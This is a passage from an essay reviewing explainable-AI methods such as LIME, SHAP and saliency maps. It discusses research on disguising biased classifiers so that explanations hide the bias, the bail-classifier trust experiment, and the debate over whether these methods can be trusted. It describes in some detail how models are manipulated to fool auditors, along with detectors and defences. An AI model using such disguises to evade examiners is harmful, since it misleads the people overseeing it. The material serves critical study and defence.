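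Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank whose classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds the applicant's taxes, which are always 40% of income, as a third feature. It can then give income and taxes enormous weights of opposite sign that cancel for every real applicant. The decisions don't change, but gender looks negligible beside the two financial features. A single tax allowance or typing error would upset the cancellation, and the enormous weights would then affect the decision. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. Their image experiments are more worrying, because no exact rule connects the features in images. They trained networks on three standard image collections so that the explanations resembled the number 42 whatever the picture, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

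The theorem also matters for models that nobody has manipulated. Training does not determine the slopes that lead out of the data, so they are more or less accidental. Anders and colleagues think these slopes cause much of the noise in saliency maps.

Anders and colleagues repair the explanation by removing those slopes and keeping only the part that points along the data. In the bank example, this discards whatever depends on a mismatch between income and taxes. With their weights, the repaired gradient is 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, for both the original classifier and the disguised one. On the image networks, the repaired maps of the original and manipulated models also looked much alike. When they trained a network specifically to defeat the repair, they had much less success than against the raw maps.

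The software needs an estimate of which directions lie within the data, and producing it is the computationally demanding part. For simple images, Anders and colleagues estimated the directions from each picture's nearest neighbours. CIFAR10's small colour photographs were too sparse for that, so they trained a separate network, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the same task for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, as challenging and computationally demanding.

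### Questioning the model near real cases

The equivalent fix for LIME and SHAP is to run the model only on plausible inputs. If a disguised model can't distinguish an altered copy of an applicant's data from a real application, it has to treat both the same way, and the bias becomes visible.

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, list five defences of this kind against Slack and colleagues' disguise. The defences differ mainly in where the plausible inputs come from. One draws SHAP's reference cases from the neighbourhood of the case being explained, another lets the user rule out impossible combinations of features, and others generate realistic substitutes for the missing values. All five worked in their developers' tests, but Baniecki and Biecek add that attacks designed to get round a defence were still unexplored in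 this field. They overlook the attempt by Anders and colleagues to get round their own repair. Their warning is still fair for the LIME and SHAP defences, because a defence has passed only an easy test if the attacker did not know about it.

Carmichael and Scheirer give the most detailed account of how such a defence performs. Their examiner can only submit cases and see the decisions, which is a realistic position for an outsider, and she has collected some real cases of her own. For each artificial case, the software looks at the most similar real ones and checks whether the model's decision fits in with them. The score is

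$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours that got the same decision and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to those that got a different one. Suppose the model accepts an artificial applicant. If the accepted neighbours are at a distance of 1 and the rejected ones at 3, the score is 0.75 and the decision looks normal. With the distances swapped the score is 0.25. The software throws out cases with abnormally low scores, generates new ones in their place, and only then computes the explanation. On all three datasets, the resulting explanations of disguised classifiers were very close to the explanations of the undisguised ones.

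The same scores can also show whether a model is disguised. An undisguised model should behave about the same on artificial cases as on similar real ones, while a disguised model shows a gap between the two. For SHAP, the gaps ranged from −0.05 to 0.00 for undisguised models and from 0.12 to 0.25 for disguised ones, which leaves ample room for a threshold. For LIME, the undisguised models reached 0.11 and the disguised ones started at 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer report detecting every disguise without a false alarm, but with LIME they could do so only because they knew where to set the threshold. An examiner who must set it in advance, for a lender she has never examined, would not know where to put it.

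LIME does worse here because its copies are stranger, and even a model that hasn't been manipulated behaves oddly on strange inputs. The other defences also have practical drawbacks. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that the defence with user-specified constraints needs an expert to write them and works only on categorical data. Researchers were still proposing new defences in 2025, including *SHLIME*, so the problem was evidently still unsolved.

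Keeping the questions put to a model close to real data has so far worked against the disguises that people have tried. It also changes what the explanation describes. In the bank example, the repaired gradient gave taxes a weight of 0.03 for both classifiers, although the original classifier did not use taxes at all.

### True to the model or true to the data

For SHAP, this side effect has led to a long dispute about how to fill in the unknown features when computing $v(S)$. The interventional version draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the known ones. The conditional version draws them only from cases that match the known ones:

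$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathrm{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathrm{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ are the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the remaining features. If the features are independent, the two versions coincide.

The two versions differ when features are correlated. Suppose two features are always equal and have an average of 0, and we want to explain the output of the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ at $(1,1)$. In the interventional version, learning $x_2$ doesn't change the expected output, because the software fills in $x_1$ at random. The first feature therefore scores 1 and the second 0. In the conditional version, learning $x_2=1$ reveals that $x_1=1$, so whichever feature comes first in the order gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a score of ½, even though the model ignores $x_2$.

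*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls interventional scores true to the model and conditional scores true to the data, and argues that the choice between them depends on the application. In one of its examples, a linear model predicts deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index is not in the model, yet it gets a conditional score because it is correlated with features that are. That is plainly an error for someone who wants to know what the formula contains, but someone looking for hidden discrimination may not see it as one. A lender can delete race from its model and still let race influence its decisions through correlated features. Conditional scores can draw attention to this but can't prove it, because race would also get credit if it merely happened to be correlated with a legitimate ground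 for the decision.

Chen and colleagues tried both versions on two tasks. For loan applicants, they set the highest-scoring features to their average values one at a time and measured the predicted risk of default, which fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That result was almost inevitable, because the test changes one input while holding the others fixed, and the interventional score in a linear model measures the effect of exactly that change. Among real applicants, inputs change together, since those who earn more also pay more tax. The second task is more informative. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40. The model had used some genes from correlated groups and dropped the rest, and a biologist choosing genes for further experiments would want to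 know about the dropped ones too. But the interventional scores also improved with another type of linear model, which shares its weights among correlated genes, so choosing a better model solved part of the problem.

Others think one side is right. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features, because it presents correlation as an effect. Sarpong and Commey report in their survey that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum also object to the conditional approach for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland hold that the interventional version gives implausibly large scores in risk management because it evaluates the model where there are no data. "Fundamentally flawed" is too strong. A conditional score is a bad estimate of what happens when one input changes, but it can be a good measure of how much information a feature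 gives about the output, as the gene example shows.

People often don't know which version of SHAP they have. Lundberg and Lee defined it with the conditional formula but, as Chen and colleagues point out, approximated it with the interventional one. Even a specialist paper, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which compares the two versions in a tool for auditing fairness, wrongly lists Aas and colleagues as supporters of the interventional approach. One sensible alternative to choosing a version is to split the score, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) does, so that a reader can see how much comes from the model and how much from the dependence between features.

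Freiesleben and König defend explanation methods against the charge of being wrong, but they object to the slogan itself. A model fitted to data has learned nothing about regions without data, and models that perform equally well on real cases disagree there. They compare asking a model about such regions to asking a five-year-old about algebraic topology, which may get an answer but not a helpful one. They grant that these questions reveal something about the model, which can be useful for debugging or checking its robustness, but they think that for most purposes people want to know how the model behaves where it is at least supposed to be competent.

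This seems right for the applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her. She has no interest in how the bank's model would have treated a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of work history, and a dishonest bank may have rigged the answer. It is less convincing for a regulator. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) notes that users and regulators may care how a model in use performs on hypothetical cases, including ones far from the existing data. Carmichael and Scheirer's detector also depends on artificial cases, because it exposes the disguise through the mismatch between the model's behaviour on them and on real ones. A model's behaviour on off-distribution inputs can therefore be good evidence of tampering even if it is poor evidence of how the model decides.

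Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to get the benefits of both versions. Their method fills in the unknown features as the interventional version does, then discards every combination outside a region $\mathcal Z$ where real cases lie:

$$v(S)=\mathrm{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\;X\in\mathcal Z\bigr]$$

The term $do(X_S=x_S)$ means that the software sets these features rather than selecting cases that already have them. The model's behaviour outside $\mathcal Z$ cannot affect the scores, and Taufiq and colleagues report that correlations distort them less than in other methods with this protection. Someone has to draw the boundary of $\mathcal Z$, usually by training another classifier to recognise realistic cases. A boundary that is too wide allows the disguise to work again, while one that is too narrow leaves so few combinations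 that the scores behave like conditional ones.

No choice of boundary removes the difficulty completely. For the two features that are always equal, the models $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ and $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$ give the same output on every real case. A method that uses only those outputs must give both models the same explanation, so it can't show which feature each model uses. Suppose the features are race and postcode, in a city so segregated that one determines the other. A lender that refuses people by race and a lender that refuses them by postcode turn away exactly the same applicants. To tell from their decisions which lender uses race, an examiner would have to submit a fictitious applicant with the race changed and the postcode kept, but a dishonest lender can prepare an innocent answer for that kind of input.

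## Critics who would drop the methods, and the reply that each describes one aspect of a model

Freiesleben and König write that people have taken the fooling experiments as major arguments against explanation methods. They cite four works that they say call the methods wrong or question their reliability. Two of the works argue for replacing black boxes with readable models, one reports an experiment on law students, and one criticizes the lack of error rates for explanations. All four raise real problems, but none argues simply that the methods are wrong because people can fool them.

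### Law students and a biased bail classifier

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied a problem much like the lender's in the segregated city. If other features reveal a person's race, an explanation that never mentions race can match nearly every decision of a model that uses race. Their explanations are short lists of if-then rules, and they define an explanation's fidelity as the share of real cases on which its rules agree with the model.

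They also prove how high the fidelity of a misleading explanation can be. Call an explanation acceptable if it mentions the features users want to see and omits those they object to. Let $L$ be the share of cases on which two sets of rules or models disagree. For a model $B$, there is an acceptable explanation $E_+$ with

$$L(E_+,B)\;\le\;L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A$$

Here $E$ is the best explanation with no limits on what it may mention, $\epsilon_R$ is the disagreement between the model and the best acceptable substitute for it, and $\epsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost by explaining that substitute only in acceptable terms. The term $\epsilon_R$ counts twice because the proof switches from the model to the substitute and back. If $E$ disagrees with the model on 1% of decisions, and $\epsilon_R$ is 2% and $\epsilon_A$ is 0.5%, then the acceptable explanation still matches at least 94.5%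 of the decisions, which is enough for anyone who would settle for 94% fidelity.

To see how people react to such explanations, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The researchers asked them which of 37 facts about a defendant a risk model should use. The students most often ruled out race and gender. They most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

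Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a classifier that the students would probably reject. It used race and gender and ignored the two features they wanted. One of its rules rated African American men who did not pay rent as risky. Because the classifier was itself a list of rules, the researchers could show it directly to some students, while others saw one of three explanations of it. Each of the 41 students in this stage saw only one set of rules, chosen at random. The researchers asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

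| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the classifier | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation A | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation B | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation C | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The 41 students were in four groups of about ten, so 9.1% is probably one student in eleven. The percentages are therefore rough, but a gap between 9% and 88% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also support the finding, since most of them depended on whether race and gender appeared in the rules. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent the effect.

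The researchers manipulated the explanation through its settings. Their software searches for short rules that agree with the classifier, and they only had to tell it which features to leave out and which to include. They did not tamper with the model or with any defendant's data, and the method doesn't depend on off-distribution inputs. Restricting the questions to realistic cases helps against disguised classifiers, but it would not have helped the students here.

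Even so, Lakkaraju and Bastani don't conclude that anyone should abandon explanation methods. The explanation that mentioned race and gender led participants to almost the same verdict as seeing the classifier itself, so an explanation could inform people well when nobody had chosen it to win their trust. They propose letting users question the model from several angles, such as how it treats defendants of different races. They tried this with the six students who had not taken part in the main study, and only one trusted the classifier, though six people are too few to show much. They also propose using explanations that capture what causes the model's predictions instead of what correlates with them.

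### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes are unreliable even when nobody manipulates them. An explanation that matched everything a model computes would be the same function as the model. If people could understand that explanation, they could understand the model too, and nobody would need a separate explanation. An explanation of a real black box must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. A user who can't tell which cases those are cannot trust the explanation and so, Rudin concludes, cannot trust the model either.

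Rudin's argument works for the kind of explanation she has in mind, a second model meant to reproduce the first model's predictions, but not for a statement that covers only part of a model. "With £45,000 the bank would have made the loan" leaves out almost everything about the bank's model, but it is true if the model accepts the applicant at £45,000. Her point about the 10% of cases where the explanation disagrees with the model is also weaker than it seems, because anyone who can run the model can check whether the two agree in a given case.

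Rudin's better point is that an explanation can give the same answers as the model while using different features, so agreement is not enough. Her example is COMPAS, the commercial tool that produced the risk scores in the COMPAS dataset. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race received a weight, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even among people of the same age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that it may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

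A small example shows how a linear fit can go wrong in this way. Suppose a program scores people only by age, with 10 points at age 20 and 4 points at both 40 and 60. Group A consists of people aged 20 and 60, and everyone in group B is 40. Then the formula

$$\text{score}=13-0.15\times\text{age}-3\times[\text{member of group B}]$$

gives every person's score exactly. A reader would conclude that the program takes three points off members of group B compared with other people of the same age. But group membership is not among the program's inputs. The formula needs the group term only because a straight line cannot follow the program's curve.

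This is the reverse of the bail experiment, where the explanation omitted race even though the classifier used it. A fidelity check would have caught neither error.

Rudin suggests calling the output of these methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. She grants that many of the methods compute useful summary statistics, which is close to Bordt and colleagues' view of an explanation as a statistic of a function. This view is hard to reconcile with her claim that explanations must be wrong, because an average is not wrong for leaving out individual cases. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the word "explanation", which leads people to expect an account of how the model reached its prediction.

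### Whether readable models make the methods unnecessary

Rudin argues for giving up post-hoc explanations mostly because there is a better alternative. She reports that on data from Broward County, a readable model has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. The readable model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and explaining its output does not reduce the number of forms with typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, against 5% of forms with five.

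She considers a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would at least make them try such models.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn the advice into a principle that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions "if possible". Of the four works, this one comes closest to the argument from fooling. It concludes that post-hoc explanations are "wrong (or misleading) too often", and one of the several pieces of evidence it cites is an experiment in which researchers trained models to conceal unfairness from explanation methods. Rudin and colleagues also observe that someone who gets a strange explanation has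 to find out whether the model or the explanation is at fault, which makes the model harder to repair.

They compare a saliency map to an estate agent who says that the roof and back garden determined the price of a house but doesn't explain how. A better agent would compare the roof and garden with those of similar houses that had sold. The first agent's statement may be true, but it gives too little detail to be useful. The phrase "wrong (or misleading)" doesn't distinguish this fault from being false.

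How widely the principle applies depends on how often a readable model is as accurate as a complex one. Rudin and colleagues report that most algorithms perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of past strokes. They argue that when many models fit the data almost equally well, some are likely to be readable. For images, they point to neural networks designed to compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Lakkaraju and Bastani hold instead that complex models typically perform better. Rudin's claim about tables is better supported than the one about images, and it matters a good deal because most decisions about loans and bail use tables.

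Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, object to dividing models into readable ones and black boxes. They estimate that a model with as few as ten parameters is difficult to analyse. They also warn that calling a model transparent creates the illusion that it is free of bias.

The bail experiment supports that warning. Explanation C, which 88% of its readers found reassuring, is a readable list of rules. A court could adopt it as its model, which would make the rules perfectly faithful. But they would still decide about 98% of cases as the biased classifier did, using other facts as proxies for race and gender. People can read the true rules of such a model, but they have to compare outcomes across groups to learn how those rules affect each one.

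Rudin herself gives a case in which an explanation would have been enough to reveal the problem. A neural network that read X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment and not the patient. She writes that this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". So she objects mainly to relying on explanation methods for decisions about people's lives when a simpler model is available.

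### Error rates, and explanations that may be worse than none

The fourth work, *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022), is a philosophical paper that names three challenges, none of which is manipulation. One is that people want faithful explanations without saying what the explanations should be faithful to. Suppose a program unexpectedly diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease, and an explanation singles out his unusual heart rate. The explanation may describe the program correctly, but Jack may be asking about his body, where some hidden process could cause both the disease and the heart rate.

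Watson thinks researchers have argued past each other because they failed to separate these questions. He holds that neither side of the debate over the two versions of SHAP is entirely wrong, since each version suits a different purpose. Freiesleben and König defend nearly the same position, so it is odd that they list him as an opponent.

Watson's more critical point is that most methods don't report how often they are wrong. He borrows the philosopher Deborah Mayo's principle that evidence supports a claim only if the claim has survived a test that could well have exposed its faults. LIME, for example, draws its variants of the input at random, so two runs on the same case can give different scores. Suppose income scores 0.30 and age 0.28. If repeated runs typically differ by 0.05, the order of the two features means very little, but a user who sees only one run can't tell. Watson's third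 complaint is that researchers treat an explanation as a finished product, when it should be an exchange in which the user can ask more questions. Both complaints are reasons to improve the methods rather than drop them.

Leonelli (2026) makes a more sweeping critique in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, arguing that in institutions that must give consistent reasons, an explanation that varies arbitrarily across similar cases is "worse than no explanation at all" because it creates a false impression of transparency. This comes close to arguing that fragility alone is reason to stop using the methods, though Leonelli's concern is ordinary instability rather than deliberate manipulation.

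Leonelli holds that improving a method cannot remove the instability, because it comes from approximating a complex function with a simpler one. This is not true of every method, since the gradient of the slide program was unstable even though it didn't rely on a simpler function, and smoothing made it more stable.

Leonelli argues on conceptual grounds that an unstable explanation does more harm than none, but settling that question takes experiments. The bail study can't settle it, because every student saw either the classifier or an explanation of it. Students told only that the classifier was 83% accurate might have trusted it just as much as those who saw explanation C, so we can't tell how much of the misplaced trust the explanation produced.

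Leonelli also thinks Rudin's remedy is out of date, because a hospital or benefits office cannot replace a large language model with a decision tree. The proposed alternative would place a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them, between the language model and the decision. When someone applies for benefits, the language model would read the documents and suggest values for employment, income and residence. The network would then calculate the probability that the person is eligible, and the claimant could challenge any step. But the language model's reading of the documents would remain opaque, and Leonelli describes the translation from text into variables as the least certain part of the design. An office that gave up post-hoc explanations now could not yet switch to this design.

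### The partial-description reply

Freiesleben and König agree with Rudin that no explanation can be faithful to every aspect of a model, because models can be arbitrarily complex while explanations have to be simple. Rudin infers that explanations must therefore be wrong, but Freiesleben and König reply that explanations are not wrong, because "they describe the formal aspects they describe". Ghorbani and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion about saliency maps.

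On this view, each method's limits are the reason for having several. A counterfactual explanation is easy to understand, but it covers so little that someone can manipulate it without changing much of the model's overall behaviour. A partial dependence plot covers the whole dataset, but its averages can hide bad behaviour towards a few people. Freiesleben and König add, without proof, that nobody can fool all the techniques all the time.

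They still call the fooling results important. They think the results show that explanations are very hard to interpret, and that people may need more diverse evidence before drawing conclusions. They want researchers to develop methods at every level of detail, so that together the methods cover whatever behaviour matters in practice. So, much like the critics, they advise against relying on a single reassuring explanation.

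Chen and Storchan (2021), in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, draw a similar lesson for finance. They treat manipulation as a reason to develop more robust methods and recommend choosing a method by its intended use. They work for the bank J. P. Morgan, which has an interest in being able to keep using complex models. But they concede that the usefulness of the more robust methods in practice "remains to be seen".

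Biecek and Samek support the reply by comparing explanation methods to magnifying lenses. Each method brings out something different, such as how sensitive a prediction is to a feature or how two features interact. They reject the idea that all the methods approximate one true explanation. Researchers often test a method for medical images by checking whether it highlights the region an expert has marked as the tumour. A method that highlights a different region may still be right, because the model may have used something other than the tumour. A method that always highlighted the tumour would pass the test but hide this fault in the model.

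This is a good reason not to judge methods by whether their results look sensible. But the reply has a gap, because saying that every lens shows something doesn't tell anyone which lenses distort. People can check a lens by looking at an object whose shape they already know, and reject the lens if the image is distorted.

### Useful simplifications and deceptive ones

Scientists often use descriptions they know are inaccurate. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum is exact only for vanishingly small swings. The true period is about 0.2% longer than the formula gives when the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, and about 18% longer at 90 degrees. Philosophers call such a deliberate simplification an idealisation. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022) applies this idea to opaque models such as deep neural networks.

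An idealisation is helpful if what it leaves out makes little difference to the question at hand, and if its users can tell when this stops being true. By Rudin's reasoning, the pendulum formula "must be wrong" because it differs from the full equations, but a clockmaker has no reason to give it up. Replying that the formula describes what it describes is equally unhelpful, because that is still true when an engineer uses it to time a wrecking ball and gets the wrong answer.

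LIME and the common version of SHAP rely on an idealisation of this kind when they take the model's behaviour on altered copies of a case as a guide to how it treats real people. This may be close enough to true for a model that nobody has tampered with. Slack and colleagues designed their disguised classifiers to make it false. LIME still computes the same thing for these classifiers, but the simplification that made its result informative no longer holds, and readers cannot tell this from the explanation.

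This is hard to guard against because an applicant cannot see how a bank's model behaves on inputs that never occur, whereas anyone can see how far a pendulum swings. Carmichael and Scheirer's test for disguised models attempts to measure this behavior by comparing a model's decisions on artificial cases with those on similar real ones. The test requires many queries to the model and a stock of real cases, and a single applicant has neither.

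In the bail experiment, the idealisation was the omission of race and gender. This would have been harmless if the question had been how many defendants the classifier would rate as risky, since explanation C matched 98% of its decisions. But the students had to decide whether a court should use the classifier, and for that question the omission was deceptive, because the classifier's use of race settled the matter for most of them.

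### What would count against a method

The reply that every method correctly describes some aspect of a model is suspect, because it seems to imply that no experiment could show a method to be wrong. A program that printed only the first weight of a neural network would also describe one aspect of the model correctly, but nobody should use it to explain anything. Correctly describing some aspect of a model therefore can't be what makes a method worth having.

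In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) offer a partial answer. They count a method as dysfunctional if it misses the mathematical goal its designers set. For example, a search for the nearest counterfactual may stop at an input that is not the nearest, or may find none. But methods that only evaluate a formula, such as gradient methods, count as "functional by design". By this standard, a saliency map could fail only through a software bug, even if it led the doctor to the wrong half of the tissue.

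Bove and colleagues are more helpful on instability. They argue that whether an abrupt change in an explanation is a failure depends on what the user needs and how similar she thinks the two cases are.

Freiesleben and König give a fuller answer elsewhere in the same paper. They think the field's most important misconception is that an explanation method needs no purpose. They advise researchers to throw away a technique if they can't think of a situation in which its explanation would help the recipient. Once a method has a purpose, researchers can test whether it serves that purpose. If it is for debugging, they can see whether developers find more faults with it. If it is for learning about the world, they can try it on simulated data where the true relationships are known. If it is for telling rejected applicants what to do, they can test whether the advice works.

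The same explanation can be useful for one purpose but not another. Suppose a bank's model rejects a 60-year-old applicant, and the explanation is that it would have accepted her if she were 40. That is useless as advice, because she can't become younger. But if she suspects age discrimination, it is what she needs to contest the decision.

A claim for a method, written out in full, should have roughly this form: a given kind of user, applying the method to a given kind of model, will answer a given question correctly at a given rate. Such a claim can be false, and it includes the error rate that Watson asks for. Nobody could state a plausible claim of this form for the program that prints one weight.

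Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME to help people decide whether to trust a classifier. It did help an engineer inspecting her own newsgroup classifier, and the findings of Slack and colleagues don't affect her case because nobody is trying to fool her. An examiner who uses LIME on a lender's model relies on a different claim, that an explanation showing nothing wrong is good evidence that nothing is wrong with the model. Slack and colleagues refuted that claim for undefended LIME. Here, the fact that the method can be fooled is a sound reason not to use it, because the examiner's job includes catching lenders with something to hide.

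If a method is judged by its purpose, its defenders can choose that purpose after seeing the results. For example, once attributions have failed to expose discrimination, defenders can say they were only meant for debugging. Defenders therefore have to record the purpose before the test. Freiesleben and König ask that anyone proposing a method state what it is for, when its results have a clear meaning, how to read high, low and negative values, and when another method would be better. Sellers of explanation software could publish the same information.

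Whether a method is good also depends on whose purpose counts. Biecek and Samek suggest that a method is good if it provides a measurable benefit, which may differ for a patient, a radiologist and a developer. In the bail experiment, explanations that left out race and gender and added the features students wanted raised approval of a bad classifier from 9% to 88%. A company selling the classifier could call that a measurable benefit. Freiesleben and König rule this out, saying that researchers should dismiss explanations that succeed at a morally questionable purpose. They also hold that explanations should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, not compel them to trust it. Rudin and colleagues say the same of interpretable models, which they think may lead people to distrust a model just as well as to trust it.

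So the right measure is how often people accept good models and reject bad ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested only whether people reject bad models, because all their students judged the same bad classifier. An explanation that made readers reject every model would have scored perfectly in their study. A fuller experiment would add a classifier that the students approve of when they read its rules, and count how often each explanation leads them to the wrong verdict on either classifier.

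## Ways an explanation method can be wrong without being manipulated

Researchers have found that even when nobody sets out to mislead, some explanation methods barely respond to the model they are meant to explain, and some correct attributions lead readers to false conclusions. Freiesleben and König defended explanation methods against experiments involving deliberate deception. They hold that each method correctly describes one aspect of a model, but if that is right, it should certainly do so when nobody interferes.

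### Maps that survive the loss of everything a network has learned

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. Given a photograph of a bird, it draws the bird's outline. That outline can pass for an explanation of why a network recognised the bird, although the program has no access to the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether some explanation methods also produce images that depend little on the network they are meant to explain.

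"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests explanation methods in two ways. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputes the saliency map after each step. By the end the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that describes what it learned should look very different. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it matches more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only memorise its examples, and it does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they can't be describing how images relate to labels.

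Gradient saliency passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which computes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It works back through the network as the gradient does, but discards negative values at each ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps did change after training on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, and an analyst could easily have accepted them. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and GradCAM maps together, also failed.

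Integrated gradients had mixed results, as did gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. The bird remained recognisable in their maps after several layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. Multiplying by the pixel values keeps the shape visible. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, with black stored as 0, every background pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the digit stands out even in a random network. The signs do depend on the weights, but a map that displays only the size of each score doesn't show them.

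Adebayo and colleagues reject using the failing methods for tasks that depend on what a network has learned, such as debugging. They call their paper a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the images. An untrained network may respond to a handwritten digit simply because nothing else is in the picture. A trained network responds to the digit too, so both maps may be right. To test this, they designed tasks in which part of the picture is irrelevant. In one, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one.

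Their evidence consists mostly of example maps, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation doesn't depend on the model at all. That refutation is little help to an engineer with an ordinary image classifier. If her network's map would have looked the same before training, she can't use it to find out what the network has learned, even if the map happens to be right.

Passing the tests is also weak evidence in a method's favour. A program that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because new weights would give new noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues criticised the layer-by-layer test in 2023. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) cites them among several groups that studied how the results depend on choices such as the order of randomisation and the measure of similarity between maps.

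### A change of format that changes the explanation

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, examined something more mundane, the way software stores an image. One program may store black as 0 and white as 1, while another stores black as −1 and white as 0. A network trained on the first format also works on the second if someone adjusts the constants in its first layer. For a unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$, and a shift $m$ in the stored values,

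$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

The later layers receive exactly the same numbers as before, so all predictions and gradients stay the same.

Gradient times input changes with the format. A white pixel with a derivative of 2 has the value 1 in the first format, so it scores 2. In the second format its value is 0, so it scores 0, while the black pixels have the value −1 and can get large scores. For a white digit on black, the explanation moves from the digit to the background, although the picture and the prediction are unchanged.

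Integrated gradients has the same problem if its reference image consists of zeros, because that image is black in one format and white in the other. If the reference image is black in both formats, the two maps are the same. SmoothGrad averages another method's maps over noisy copies of the image, so it has the problem whenever that method does. Guided backpropagation is unaffected by the change of format but fails with random weights, so passing this test does not mean a method will pass the other.

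Both papers found faults that can appear without manipulation, although people often cite them as examples of tricking an explanation method. Kindermans and colleagues found explanations that change when the model, for all practical purposes, has not. Two honest engineers can get different explanations just by storing their images differently. Citing this paper as an example of trickery is still partly fair, because Kindermans and colleagues also constructed a shift that makes a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit, and Adebayo and colleagues call that work an attack. Adebayo and colleagues did not trick an explanation method themselves. They randomised the model's weights, which makes its predictions worthless, whereas a fooling experiment leaves the predictions intact. They found that some explanations stay the same even when the model changes completely.

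Integrated gradients correctly compares the digit with whatever image the format stores as zeros, but hardly anyone wants to know the result of that comparison, and a user who receives only the map may not know which format the software used. Whoever publishes the map can largely solve this problem by stating the reference image.

### A feature that helps only by cancelling noise

Suppose one microphone records a speaker together with traffic noise, and another, by the window, records only the traffic. Write $s$ for the speech and $n$ for the noise, so that

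$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n$$

The model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1-x_2$ recovers the speech best. It gives the two microphones weights of equal size, although the second recording contains no speech. Statisticians call a feature that helps only by removing noise from another feature a suppressor variable.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a model may need to know the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. Age then gets a large weight, although it is unrelated to the disease.

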